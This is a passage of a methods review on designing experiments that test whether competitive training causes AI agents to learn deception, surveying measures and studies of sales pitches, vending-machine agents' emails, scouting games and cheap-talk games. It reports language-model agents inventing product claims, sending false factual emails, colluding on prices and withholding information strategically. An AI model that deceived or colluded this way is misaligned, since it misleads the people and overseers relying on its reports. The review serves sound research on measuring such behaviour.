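# Experimental designs that separate competition from other causes of learned deception

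## What it takes to say that competition caused deception

AI agents trained to compete often end up misleading an opponent, a customer or an overseer. Competition may not be the cause, since many other things can lead an agent to deceive. To show that competition caused the deception, a researcher must change the competition while keeping those other possible causes the same.

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained language models to write sales pitches from product descriptions. Before training, one model's pitch for a Garmin watch case didn't mention the material. After training, its pitch offered "soft and flexible silicone material", although the researchers had instructed the model to stay true to the description, which didn't mention silicone. During training, simulated customers had chosen between pairs of the model's pitches, and El and Zou attributed the change to optimisation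 for competitive success.

That may be right, but other explanations would also account for the word "silicone" in the pitch. Customers may like a named material, in which case a lone seller would have learnt to name one too. The simulated customers lost nothing by believing a false claim, so the scoring may have favoured vivid claims over true ones. The model may have guessed, since many such cases are silicone and language models tend to fill gaps with likely details. Or more practice at writing advertising copy may have made the model exaggerate as advertisements do.

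### How an agent learns from reward

In this field, an agent is any system that chooses actions. The agents discussed here have many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make actions that brought high reward more likely. The method is attractive because nobody has to show the agent how to earn the reward, but this is also why deception can appear without anyone asking for it.

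El and Zou used a simple relative of this. The model writes two pitches for a product, twenty simulated customers vote, and the model then trains on the winning pitch while the losing one goes in the bin. (The silicone pitch came from a variant in which the model also learns to predict the customers' comments.)

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) cites a negotiation agent, built by Lewis and colleagues, that learnt to deceive through self-play without being designed to.

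A training run takes an agent from its starting parameters to its finished state under fixed settings. The order of the examples and the actions the agent tries vary by chance, so two runs with identical settings can produce agents that behave differently. Each experimental condition, or arm, therefore needs several runs.

### Deception by effect and deception by intent

The sender is the agent that has private information and sends a message, and the receiver is the agent that acts on the message. Deception is a false or misleading message that benefits the sender if the receiver acts on it. It counts as learned if training made it more frequent.

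This functional definition describes what the signal does and leaves open what, if anything, the sender had in mind. The idea comes from the study of animals. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) adapt a version from Mitchell (1986), in which a receiver registers a signal Y, acts in a way that suits Y because Y normally means X, X is untrue, and the sender benefits. An angler fish waving its lure can meet these conditions without thinking about what its prey believes.

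The benefit clause helps separate deception from error. A model that invents a citation because it lacks the real one has made an error, which researchers call a hallucination, but some errors happen to please the reader. To tell these lucky errors from deception, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in their survey *AI Deception*, propose three observable signs. The signal becomes more likely as its value to the sender rises, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver believes and does, which an experimenter can check by intervening. A single silicone pitch can't meet this test, but a pattern of invented materials could if they appeared most often where they win sales.

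Functional definitions of deception differ. Chen and colleagues compare the receiver's belief with the sender's belief rather than with the facts, so applying their definition still requires working out what the model believes. Ward and colleagues do not require the sender to benefit from deceiving. Under their test, a sender has an incentive to deceive if it can sway the receiver only because the receiver cannot see some fact, and the receiver would act differently if it could. They apply the test to an AI that earns reward for accurate predictions about a diamond in a vault. The AI reports in coordinates too precise for its human operator to understand, so the human has to guess. The case counts as an incentive to deceive even though the AI gains nothing from the human's ignorance. That breadth may be welcome in safety work, but it seems too wide for a study of competition, because competition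 changes what the sender stands to gain.

Ward went on, with Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli, to a definition that puts intention back in. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it and try it out. The setting is a structural causal game: a diagram of which variables affect which and who observes what, with payoffs for each player. A sender deceives a receiver about a proposition if three things hold:

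- the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision;
- the receiver believes the proposition, and it is false;
- the sender does not believe it.

Belief and intention each have a behavioural test. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed it to be false. An agent intends an outcome if it would be content to switch to another policy (a rule for choosing actions) if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

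The worked example is a small war game. A sender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It defends or retreats, and the receiver, who wants to attack only a weak sender, sees the move and decides whether to attack. The sender earns 2 for escaping attack and 1 for making the move that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). If the receiver attacks whoever retreats, a weak sender earns 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it bluffs. If the receiver's decision is instead fixed at "do not attack", the weak sender still earns 2 by defending but would earn 3 by retreating, so it no longer has a reason to bluff. The sender was therefore bluffing in order to prevent the attack, which is what the definition means by intention.

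Under the functional definition, the experimenter only needs to count cases of deception. The game's log records the facts, the message, the receiver's action and the sender's payoff, which are enough to calculate a rate for each arm. Under the intent-based definition, the experimenter must hold the receiver's response fixed and see whether the misleading signal persists. In the sales case, this would mean a customer who buys whatever the seller says. But a trained model does not replan when the payoffs change without its knowledge, so the experimenter has to retrain it or tell it about the change. Taylor and Bergen come close to telling the model with a condition in which the other player has already moved before the message is sent.

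Sahbane and colleagues check for deception by running through every possible setting of the game. This works for their two toy games, but they warn that it might become intractable in larger ones. The extra work lets researchers tell a bluff from a side effect like the one in the vault. The functional count looks like the better main measure for comparing arms, with the intent test as a supplement where the game is small enough.

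### Competition as a property of payoffs

Competition is a payoff structure in which one agent gains wholly or partly at another's expense. Whether two agents compete therefore depends on their payoffs, not their attitudes. A rival is an agent whose success lowers the payoff of the agent under study. Agents' interests may coincide (a common-interest game), conflict completely (zero-sum) or conflict in part (general-sum). A second game from Sahbane and colleagues is general-sum because nine times in ten the sender does best when the receiver guesses a number correctly, and one time in ten it does better if the receiver guesses wrong.

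The definition does not specify who loses when a competitor gains, so experimenters need to state this explicitly. In poker, the rival is also the person being deceived. In the sales experiment, the rival is the other seller's pitch, while the person being deceived is a customer who gains and loses nothing in the simulation. "Removing the competition" could therefore mean removing the other seller or changing how the seller's interests relate to the buyer's, and there is no reason to expect these changes to have the same result.

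Competition also usually comes with other possible causes of deception. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of more than 1,500 test cases for deception in language-model agents, sorts the outside conditions that may prompt deception into pressure, incentive, opportunity and conflict. A contest can easily involve all four. Experiments need to separate competition from four accompanying factors in particular.

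One other possible cause of deception is the presence of other agents, whether or not they compete. Agents on a team that shares its reward have each other but no competition, and the vault AI leaves a human misled although neither gains at the other's expense. An agent that trains alone with no receiver has nobody to deceive, so comparing it with an agent in a contest doesn't separate the effect of having a rival from the effect of having someone to deceive.

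Competitive wording can also change a model's behaviour, even without training. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) put the same four untrained-for-the-task language models through debates with and without a prompt describing the discussion as a zero-sum game whose loser "will be removed from the platform". When the task was to write short persuasive essays, the prompt raised a score for what they call over-competition from 0.27 to 1.18, and the factual accuracy of the essays fell from 0.50 to 0.26. On a question-answering task with definite answers, the score rose much less, from 0.07 to 0.19. The score covers puffery, aggressiveness, inflammatory tone and flattery, so it does not measure deception, though puffery is close to it. Still, a few sentences of prompt produced a large change in behaviour with no reward behind them. In the sales experiment, by contrast, the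 payoffs in training were competitive, but the instructions to the sales model mentioned no rival. Wording and payoffs can therefore be varied separately, and an experiment that changes both together cannot show which one mattered.

Scarcity means a shortage of whatever the agent is trying to get. A lone seller with a monthly quota and few customers faces scarcity without a rival, and two sellers can compete for first place in a market with plenty of customers. But contests tend to create scarcity. If only one pitch in each pair can win, the average reward is half of what it would be if every pitch were rewarded. An agent might deceive more because rewards have become rare, in which case an experimental arm with equally rare rewards and no rival would show the same increase in deception.

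Lastly, competition can strengthen optimisation. In self-play the standard rises as the agent improves, so the agent can usually still gain by changing, whereas an agent training alone against a fixed target may reach the top score and stop changing. Stronger optimisation of a persuasion score might lead to exaggeration even without competition. The effects of competition and stronger optimisation are very hard to separate in the sales experiment, because both pitches in a training pair came from the same model. The procedure could equally be described as a contest between sellers or as picking the better of two samples.

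### The question as a counterfactual

The causal question is how much this agent would deceive after the same training if its gain did not come at a rival's expense.

Nobody can observe the answer for a single agent, since a given run either has a rival in it or does not. What an experimenter can do is train several agents each way and compare the averages. Write D for the rate of deception. The effect of competition is then

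D(after training with a rival) − D(after training without one),

where everything else about the training is the same in both arms. Many studies of trained models compare the model after training with the model before it, and the following identity shows what that comparison contains:

D(after, rival) − D(before) = [D(after, rival) − D(after, no rival)] + [D(after, no rival) − D(before)].

The first bracket is the effect of competition, and the second is everything else that training did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misdescribes products in 1% of its pitches before training and 3% after training with a rival. If an arm trained without a rival ends at 2.5%, competition accounts for 0.5 of the 2 percentage point increase. If that arm ends at 1%, competition accounts for all of it. The before-and-after figures are the same in both cases. The first bracket could also be negative,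 because a rival who can expose a lie might make lying less profitable.

Competition makes a real difference if it changes the amount of deception, even if deception has other causes and can occur without competition.

It is hard to remove competition while keeping the training otherwise the same. Removing a rival usually changes how often the agent earns reward and how quickly it improves, and it may change how many chances it has to deceive. There is also more than one way to remove competition, such as taking the other agent away or keeping it and rewarding both agents for the same outcome. This choice determines which question the experiment answers.

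### Other candidate causes

Several other things could fill the second bracket, or leak into the first if they differ between the arms. They can operate together.

- The reward may be misspecified, so that, working exactly as written, it ranks some deceptive behaviour above the honest behaviour its designer wanted.
- The environment may contain an exploit, meaning a bug, leak or loophole in the simulator or scorer that gives reward by a route the designer did not intend.
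- The model may have had the habit already: *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a deception rate above 0.84 for bidding agents before any adaptation had taken place.
- The habit may go back to imitation, since the text that language models learn from contains plenty of bluffing and sales talk.
- The model may have learnt a goal that matched the reward during training and comes apart from it elsewhere, which Chen and colleagues list as goal misgeneralisation.
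- Private information and a receiver who believes what it hears may be enough, whatever the payoffs of any third party.
- Conditions at the time of testing, such as weak supervision or unfamiliar inputs, may set off deception that training did nothing to increase.
- The false statement may be an ordinary error that happened to pay.
- The difference between two arms may be chance variation between runs.

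## Measuring deception so that conditions can be compared

The effect of competition is the difference in deception rates between two arms, so the rate has to mean the same thing in both. A measure can correctly identify which agents deceive more within one arm and still give misleading comparisons between arms. An agent with a rival may talk less, since anything it says could help the rival. It may also make offers and denials where a team member would report what it has seen. A contest may also create more or fewer situations in which a lie would benefit the agent. Any of these differences can change the score even if the agent is no more or less willing to deceive.

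A deception rate is the number of deceptive acts divided by the number of occasions for them, and competition can affect both. Researchers count the acts in four main ways.

### Comparing messages with actions

Researchers can measure deception by comparing the action an agent announced with the action it took. This action-message mismatch is easy to count when messages name a move in the game, because nobody has to judge the wording. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) applies the count to language models in a sustainability game. When agents had not been given permission to lie, 44% of their stated intentions for the next turn were dishonest by this test. The share rose to 65% when they had permission.

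An agent whose action doesn't match its announcement may have been sincere when it spoke, though, and changed its mind later. Shi (2026), in *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, separated planned deception from changes of mind by asking each agent for a private plan before its announcement. In the Diner's Dilemma, friends split a bill equally, so whoever orders the expensive dish shifts part of its cost to the others. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke its word in 96.7% of cases in this game, and in 99.9% of those its announcement had differed from its private plan. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone loses heavily unless somebody accepts a small loss. GPT-5.2 broke its word in 29.2% of cases in this game, but in only 4.5% of those had its announcement differed from its plan. More often it announced that it would volunteer, saw that others had volunteered too,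 and dropped out.

A plain mismatch count treats these cases alike. If agents in a competitive arm receive more late news about what others are doing, they will produce more mismatches even if they are no less sincere. A private planning stage helps, but Shi suspects that it also prompts agents to plan deception, so every arm would need the same one. The count also misses lies about facts, as in the silicone watch case, which involved no announced action.

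### Checking claims against the log

The researcher can check factual claims against the simulator's log, which records details such as who paid whom and what was in stock. The same rule then applies in every arm, whatever the tone of the message.

Many misleading statements make no claim that can be checked. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of Among Us in which language models played both the crew and the hidden impostors working against it. Deception mostly took the form of equivocation, not outright lies. All the agents relied mainly on directives, such as "let's vote", which can't be checked against a game log. The impostors shifted slightly towards explanations and denials, so the checkable share of an agent's talk probably varied with its role. If competition moved agents from false statements to vague ones, a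 log check would detect less of their deception.

A claim that the log contradicts may still be an honest error. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, faced this problem with emails from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation maintained by Andon Labs. Typically, four agents each run a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. They share customers, and each is scored on its own profit. The instructions don't mention honesty or deception. Across 20 runs, agents built on 13 language models sent one another 2,583 emails.

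Li and colleagues had a language model sort the emails and extract checkable claims, which ordinary code then compared with the event log. They labelled 12.6% of the emails misaligned, a category that also covers price-fixing, manipulation and threats. About 65% of the misaligned emails were classed as false factual claims. The researchers left out claims about an agent's cash balance, because balances change during the simulated day and checking against a single logged value made too many honest statements look false. This problem would be especially likely to distort a comparison between arms if one arm traded more than the other.

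### Separating error from deception

Li and colleagues then had a model read summaries of each sender's reasoning from just before it sent the email. For the 131 false-claim emails with reasoning available, the model found no summary that confirmed an intention to mislead. Two judges from other companies' model families found such confirmation for 4 of 127 emails and 5 of 105.

Summaries leave things out, so these counts are lower bounds. But the same audit confirmed intent in 33 of the 218 flagged emails with available reasoning, mostly cases of collusion. None of the 33 was a false claim, so they make up 38% of the 87 emails flagged for something else. The audit can evidently find intent when a model writes it down, although a model might write down a plan to fix prices more readily than a plan to lie. It also found 69 emails that had passed the earlier checks even though the reasoning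 showed that the model was knowingly misrepresenting something.

Carelessness seems to explain many of the false claims. Some 755 emails contained a claim that the sender could have checked with one of its tools, but the sender had checked at least one such claim immediately beforehand in only 20.5% of them. Most of the false claims were about past payments or transfers of products. The agents could have checked all 137 false payment claims against a banking ledger. In 73% of these cases, the sender had read the ledger within the preceding simulated day and still got the payment wrong. No tool could verify the claims about product transfers, and it is impossible to tell from the log whether the sender misremembered or lied.

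Li and colleagues argue that the agents were not merely confused, because the agents kept 56.9% of the transfer promises in misaligned emails and only 31.5% of those in neutral ones. This is decent evidence that the senders could carry out a plan. It is much weaker evidence that the false payment claims weren't mistakes, because an agent can keep a promise and still misremember a payment.

To compare arms, a researcher needs to know whether the rate of honest mistakes differs between them, but doesn't need to determine the intent behind each email. The rate may well differ. Emails from agents low on stock had 1.58 times the odds of being misaligned, though the association weakened when other judge models supplied the labels. Li and colleagues could not tell whether these agents misstated facts to obtain supplies or just checked less. Since contests tend to create scarcity, a competitive arm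 could produce more false claims through haste alone.

The direction of false claims helps distinguish deception from honest bookkeeping errors, which should hurt the sender about as often as they help it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the arm without a rival 6% of claims are false in the sender's favour and 5% are false to its detriment, while in the competitive arm the figures are 9% and 8%. The competitive arm has more falsehood, but the excess in the sender's favour is 1 percentage point in both. Honest errors may also favour the sender, for example if an agent tends to assume that a payment it planned went through. If the same tendency appears in both arms, subtracting one arm's excess from the other's will remove it.

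### Measuring what the receiver comes to believe

True statements can mislead, and a false one may fool nobody. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, therefore measure the listener's beliefs. In one of their tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to come and see a house. The truth is a list φ of features, each 1 if the house has it and 0 if it doesn't, and the buyer's beliefs b give each feature a probability. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

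(distance from φ to b after the conversation − distance from φ to b before it) ÷ n,

where distance is the sum of the absolute differences across the features and n is the number of things the seller said.

Suppose a house has no garage, and a buyer initially puts the probability that it has one at 0.5. If the seller mentions "plenty of room for your car" and the buyer's estimate rises to 0.9, the estimate is 0.4 further from the truth. If the seller admits that there is no garage and the estimate falls to 0.05, it is 0.45 closer. An older measure, deceptive regret, records only how far beliefs move, so it would score the admission as slightly more deceptive than the hint.

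Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness. Their ratings correlated at 0.788 with belief misalignment, 0.738 with deceptive regret, and 0.609 with a count of false statements. Belief misalignment's lead over deceptive regret is small for a sample of 60 dialogues, but the choice of measure can change which condition looks worst. When Abdulhai and colleagues counted deceptive utterances, a bargaining task scored highest of their four tasks, at 0.395, and a charity appeal scored 0.170. By belief misalignment, the charity appeal scored highest, at 0.512, and the bargaining task lowest, at 0.362.

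The formula divides by the number of utterances, which makes arms hard to compare if competition changes how much agents talk. A seller who plants a false belief in two sentences scores five times as high as one who takes ten, unless the scores are later rescaled to correct for this. The total change in belief per conversation is a safer measure in such cases. The score also depends on the listener. Abdulhai and colleagues assume a naive listener who takes most statements as true, whereas the real receivers in a competitive arm may have learnt to distrust the sender. Using the same fixed listener for all arms keeps that distrust out of the measure of the sender's behaviour. Finding out whether messages influence the real receivers requires separate tests of the communication channel. The naive listener's beliefs also don't change when the sender leaves something out, and they change in the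 same way after an honest mistake as after a lie.

### Ratings by a model acting as judge

A language model can read a transcript and judge whether each message is deceptive. This is the most flexible of the four measures, and it can catch hints and slanted framing that a log check misses. But in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, these judgements tracked human ratings less closely than belief misalignment did (0.672 for a yes-or-no verdict on each utterance and 0.584 for a five-point rating).

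An imperfect judge can still support a fair comparison if it makes the same mistakes in both arms. Suppose it flags a share s of the deceptive messages and a share f of the honest ones. If the true rate is D, the measured rate is

sD + f(1 − D),

and with the same s and f in both arms, the measured difference is (s − f) times the true one. The judge shrinks the difference, but keeps its direction as long as s is larger than f. Now let the true rate be 10% in both arms and s be 0.9, and suppose that pushy language makes the judge suspicious, so that f is 0.02 without a rival and 0.08 with one. The measured rates are 10.8% and 16.2%, and the whole difference comes from the judge.

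Agreement between judges is only partly reassuring. Li and colleagues repeated their classification with two other judge models and obtained overall rates of 11.5% and 10.4%, compared with the original 12.6%. Among the flagged emails, however, pairs of judges agreed only 73 to 75% of the time, mostly because one judge had missed a checkable claim. To check the original judge, one person, who had also written the codebook, labeled 50 emails. In an experiment with several arms, people would need to label a sample from each arm, since a judge can score well overall and still be harsher on one of them.

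### Dividing by opportunities instead of messages

Even if a researcher counts the deceptive acts perfectly, the choice of denominator can reverse the result. In this invented example, the agents in each arm have 1,000 chances to report something that only they know.

| | Without a rival | With a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chances to report | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Messages sent | 900 | 300 |
| Deceptive messages | 180 | 90 |
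| Deceptive share of messages | 20% | 30% |
| Deceptive messages per 100 chances | 18 | 9 |

The agents with a rival deceive more per message but half as much per opportunity to speak, and their receivers get half as many lies. The per-message rate also compares unlike occasions, because the 300 on which the competitive agents chose to speak may be the ones where they had most to gain from speaking. More data won't fix this, because competition influenced the choice to speak, and that choice determines which occasions are counted.

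The opportunity-adjusted rate of deception is the number of deceptive acts divided by the number of occasions on which deception was possible. It equals how often agents speak when they have the chance, multiplied by how often they deceive when they speak. The rate is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 without a rival and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 with one, even though agents with a rival deceive more often when they speak. It makes sense to report both factors, because the combined rate alone can make agents look more honest when they are only speaking less.

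Something close to this happened in an experiment from *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, which Shi, Zhang and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Shi's thesis describes the experiment at length under the name "Strategic Silence". Four agents, all running GPT-5.4, scout four regions around a settlement that uses up one unit of food and one of water in each of ten rounds. Each agent sees only the region it is in. In every round it writes a private plan, may send one public and one private message, and then moves, gathers, deposits supplies or stays put. In the aligned condition, all four agents have the goal "Ensure settlement survival." In the competitive condition, each agent's goal is to end with more resources than any other agent. The mixed condition has two aligned agents, one competitive agent and one whose goal is to visit every region. Each condition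 ran 50 times, without training.

Shi compared each report with a log of what the sender had personally observed. The deceptive categories were fabrication, denying that anything notable had happened when it had, and vagueness about large quantities. A judge model then compared the agent's private plans with these labels to decide whether the agent had planned to deceive. An agent that planned to withhold something and then sent nothing also counted as having planned to deceive.

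| | Aligned | Mixed | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per agent per round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Deceptive share of classifiable messages | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
| Deceptive messages per 100 agent-rounds | 23.25 | 14.20 | 7.95 |
| Agent-rounds with planned deception, including silence | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| Agent-rounds with unplanned deception | 20.10% | 12.20% | 6.15% |

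The aligned agents deceived more per message than the competitive ones, by 0.65 standard deviations. The gap grew to 2.22 standard deviations per agent-round (one agent in one round) because the competitive agents had largely stopped talking and started hoarding. Competitive agents were slightly more deceptive than agents in the mixed condition per message, but much less deceptive per agent-round.

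The competitive condition has the least deception if only deceptive messages count, but the most if planned withholding counts as well. In that condition, 92.9% of the rounds with planned deception contained no deceptive message, compared with 61.1% in the aligned condition. Planned and unplanned deception together account for 24.85% of agent-rounds for the aligned agents, 22.35% for the mixed groups and 30.80% for the competitive agents.

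There are reasons to doubt both orderings. The log contained only what an agent had seen itself, so an agent that truthfully passed on a colleague's report about a region it had never visited counted as fabricating. Shi chose this rule deliberately, to catch agents that present hearsay as observation. But agents trying to keep a settlement alive have more reason to pass information on, so the rule probably raises the aligned rate more than the competitive one. The figures for planned silence are biased in the other direction, because the prompt asked every agent to consider "what's in your interest to share or keep private", and an agent ordered to finish ahead of the others will naturally answer that it should keep things private. The aligned condition also included some competition, since all agents read that survivors would be ranked by personal gold.

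Shi concludes that deception followed environmental pressure more than goals. In all three conditions, fabrication rose from 5–15% of messages in the first round to 32–41% in the last. But as Shi acknowledges, supplies, threats and the approaching end of the game also changed from round to round. A safer conclusion is that the same transcripts support opposite answers about competition, depending on what the researcher counts and divides by.

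### Counting the occasions on which a lie would pay

An agent-round is only a rough stand-in for an opportunity, since an agent in an empty region has a turn but little to lie about. In small games, a researcher can list the opportunities exactly. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, did this for six games with simultaneous moves, nine language models and groups of three to five players. They went through the possible combinations of public announcements, treating combinations as the same if they differed only in which player had said what. For each one they calculated a player's incentive to deceive:

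incentive = best payoff available if the others keep their word − payoff from keeping one's own word.

A player has a profitable opportunity to lie whenever it would gain by departing from its announcement. In one version of the Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer gets $0, anyone else gets $1 if somebody volunteers, and everyone loses $5 if nobody does. A player who has announced "yes" alongside another volunteer can gain $1 by dropping out. If it is the only volunteer, dropping out costs it $5, so lying is not profitable. If everyone has announced "no", a player that volunteers saves itself and the group from the $5 loss. This also counts as a lie because the player's action differs from its announcement.

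The researchers sorted lies by whether they helped the liar and whether they harmed the group. For each category, they calculated an exploitation rate by dividing the number of lies told by the number of situations that allowed one. The models broke their announcements in 56.6% of situations overall. They told profitable lies that did the group no harm in 72.9% of the situations that allowed them, and selfish lies, which profit the liar at the group's expense, in 38.4%. The Volunteer's Dilemma offers no opportunity for selfish lies, so a rate of zero in that game would not show whether the model was willing to tell them.

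These figures measure a rather narrow act. To give every model the same opportunities, the researchers assigned the announcements, so the models broke promises they had not chosen to make. Each model also played against written descriptions of other players' announcements, so there was nobody to deceive. Finally, the incentive assumes that the others keep their word, and a model may reasonably doubt that they will if players like itself break theirs more than half the time.

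The method carries over to trained agents if the environment, not the agent, determines what counts as an opportunity to deceive. Otherwise, an agent that makes more promises creates more opportunities to break them. In a sales experiment, an opportunity could be any product feature that would put a customer off if described truthfully, whether or not the pitch mentions it.

Dividing the number of lies by only the profitable opportunities can also remove part of the effect under study. Suppose the agents in each arm have 1,000 occasions to deceive, and a lie would be profitable on 200 of them without a rival and on 500 with one. If the agents lie on 40% of the profitable occasions in both arms, and never otherwise, the exploitation rates are identical, but the agents tell 80 lies without a rival and 200 with one. Competition caused more deception by making it profitable more often. The rate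 over all possible occasions captures that effect and should be the main measure, while the exploitation rate helps to explain it. To find out whether training also changed the agents' readiness to deceive, the researcher can give the trained agents from both arms the same test situations with the same payoffs.

### What to settle before training

Raters, human or model, should not know which arm a message came from. Li and colleagues replaced the senders' addresses and removed the names of models and companies before classification, and Taylor and Bergen also blinded their labelling. Hiding the arm is harder because a message may mention the rival or sound competitive. The researcher can remove explicit references and then ask the raters to guess the arm. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the researcher needs to check their ratings against the log.

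The log has to record the facts at the time each message is sent, along with everything the sender had seen and been told. An analyst can then distinguish a false statement from a true one that the sender had no grounds for, and avoid mistaking truthful hearsay for invention.

Withholding needs to be recorded separately, since silence is not a message and often isn't deceptive. Researchers can count it from what happens in the environment, without relying on agents' private plans. For example, it counts as one case of withholding if an agent knew a drought was due in two rounds, had a free channel to someone the drought would hurt, and did not mention it. An agent that reports the food in its region but leaves out the drought is also withholding, although Shi's rules would class its message as truthful.

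Finally, the researcher should use pilot runs, kept out of the results, to fix the categories, the denominator and the judge's instructions before training begins. Shi first tried to detect planned deception by searching for words such as "private" and "hide", and roughly 94% of the flagged cases were false alarms. An appendix to the thesis also gives message-level rates that differ from the main results for the same model, goals and reasoning setting: 32.44% for aligned agents, 22.37% for mixed groups and 17.51% for competitive agents. The competitive agents therefore deceive less per message than the mixed groups, the reverse of the main results. Shi mentions revisions to the classifier, which may explain the discrepancy.

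## The matched single-agent baseline

The simplest way to build an arm without competition is to copy the competitive arm and delete the rival, but a rival usually serves several functions in training, and deleting it removes them all.

### What has to stay the same

The two arms should match in several ways before training begins. Both should start from the same model, because a model that already exaggerates takes little training to become deceptive. They should use the same task, items and instructions. They should also have the same audience, since an agent rewarded for pleasing an audience will learn whatever that audience likes. Finally, the agents should have the same private information, because a seller can't hide a fault it doesn't know about.

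The training also has to match, starting with the number of updates, which is the number of times the algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters. More updates can take an agent further from where it began, whatever the direction.

The reward scale covers the size and spread of the rewards. Suppose a sale earns 1 and a failed pitch earns 0. In an even contest, an agent succeeds half the time, so the variance of its reward is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a lone agent's customers, who have no alternative, buy 95% of the time, the variance is only 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, because good and bad pitches nearly always earn the same reward. The lone agent then has less to learn from and might stay honest only because it has changed less.

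Selection strength is how much higher the audience scores the messages that training reinforces than the agent's average message. It can differ between arms that look well matched, such as two that each discard half the messages. If scores are normally distributed, keeping the better message of each random pair gives an average score 0.56 standard deviations above the overall mean. Scoring every message separately and keeping the top half gives 0.80, which is about 40% stronger selection.

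In the sales experiment by El and Zou, simulated customers choose between two pitches. If one pitch were removed, the researcher would have to ask a different question, such as whether the customer would buy the product. Agreeable customers might say yes to almost everything, which would raise the average reward, shrink its spread, and leave the model training on nearly everything it wrote. Deception would probably change little in this single-agent arm, and the researcher would then attribute to competition an effect that selection may have produced.

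### Three simulated markets

El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two freely downloadable language models with about eight billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each market had 1,024 items each for training and testing. In all three markets, the researchers instructed the models to stay faithful to the source and did not mention a competing message.

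The audience was GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, playing twenty characters, each with a biography. They included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

Rejection fine-tuning, the basic method, trains the model on the winning message of each pair and the reasoning it wrote before that message. Text feedback is a variant that also trains the model to predict the characters' comments. Each model went through its training items once, which for rejection fine-tuning took about 64 updates of sixteen examples each.

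The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on the test items. The gains below are percentage points above a 50% win rate.

| | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +0.08 | +0.52 | +6.26 | +5.93 |
| Elections | +2.41 | +3.04 | +4.16 | +4.87 |
| Social media | +5.44 | +7.51 | +2.82 | +2.43 |

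GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, judged the messages. For misrepresentation, it checked for conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive in commerce. For disinformation, it checked for numbers or statistics that weren't in the source, so an invented material like silicone would not have counted as disinformation. The next table gives the percentage of messages it flagged.

| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
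|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

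Three of the five behaviours come close to deception, but populism and unsafe encouragement are not deception. The rate rose under both training methods for nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour. El and Zou conclude that optimising for competitive success erodes alignment.

Two results fit this conclusion badly. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57% with rejection fine-tuning, but its win rate barely changed. If the model had learnt to deceive because deception wins customers, its win rate should have risen too. Llama's disinformation on social media fell by 15% with rejection fine-tuning and 29% with text feedback, even though its posts became more popular.

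The percentages also make some changes look larger than they are. Qwen's 57% rise is an increase from about nine flagged pitches to about fifteen, out of 1,024. If each pitch is an independent draw, that increase is roughly one standard error. For elections, the abstract reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism, but the gain came from Llama trained with text feedback, and the increases came from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning.

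In the appendices, El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town, which provides a useful check on chance variation. The untrained model writes without knowing who its audience is, so its rates should be the same in both versions apart from chance. But untrained Llama's disinformation rate on social media was 7.78% in one version and 5.86% in the other, a gap almost as large as the fall after training with text feedback. Qwen's rise on social media is less likely to be due to chance, because its rate with text feedback reached 4.79% with both audiences. The published standard deviations don't show whether these changes are due to chance, since they cover three readings by the judge and not repeated training runs.

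### Competition or audience approval

El and Zou compare each trained model with its untrained version. They include no arm trained without competition, so they can't separate the effect of competition from the other effects of training. Vending-Bench Arena has single-agent runs to compare with its competitive ones, but the comparison measures profit, not deception.

It isn't even clear that the training was competitive, since one model wrote both messages in each pair and lost nothing whichever won.

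A little algebra shows how this procedure could increase exaggeration. Suppose a share p of the model's messages exaggerate, and an exaggerated message beats a plain one with probability w. The share of exaggerated messages among the winners is then

p² + 2p(1 − p)w.

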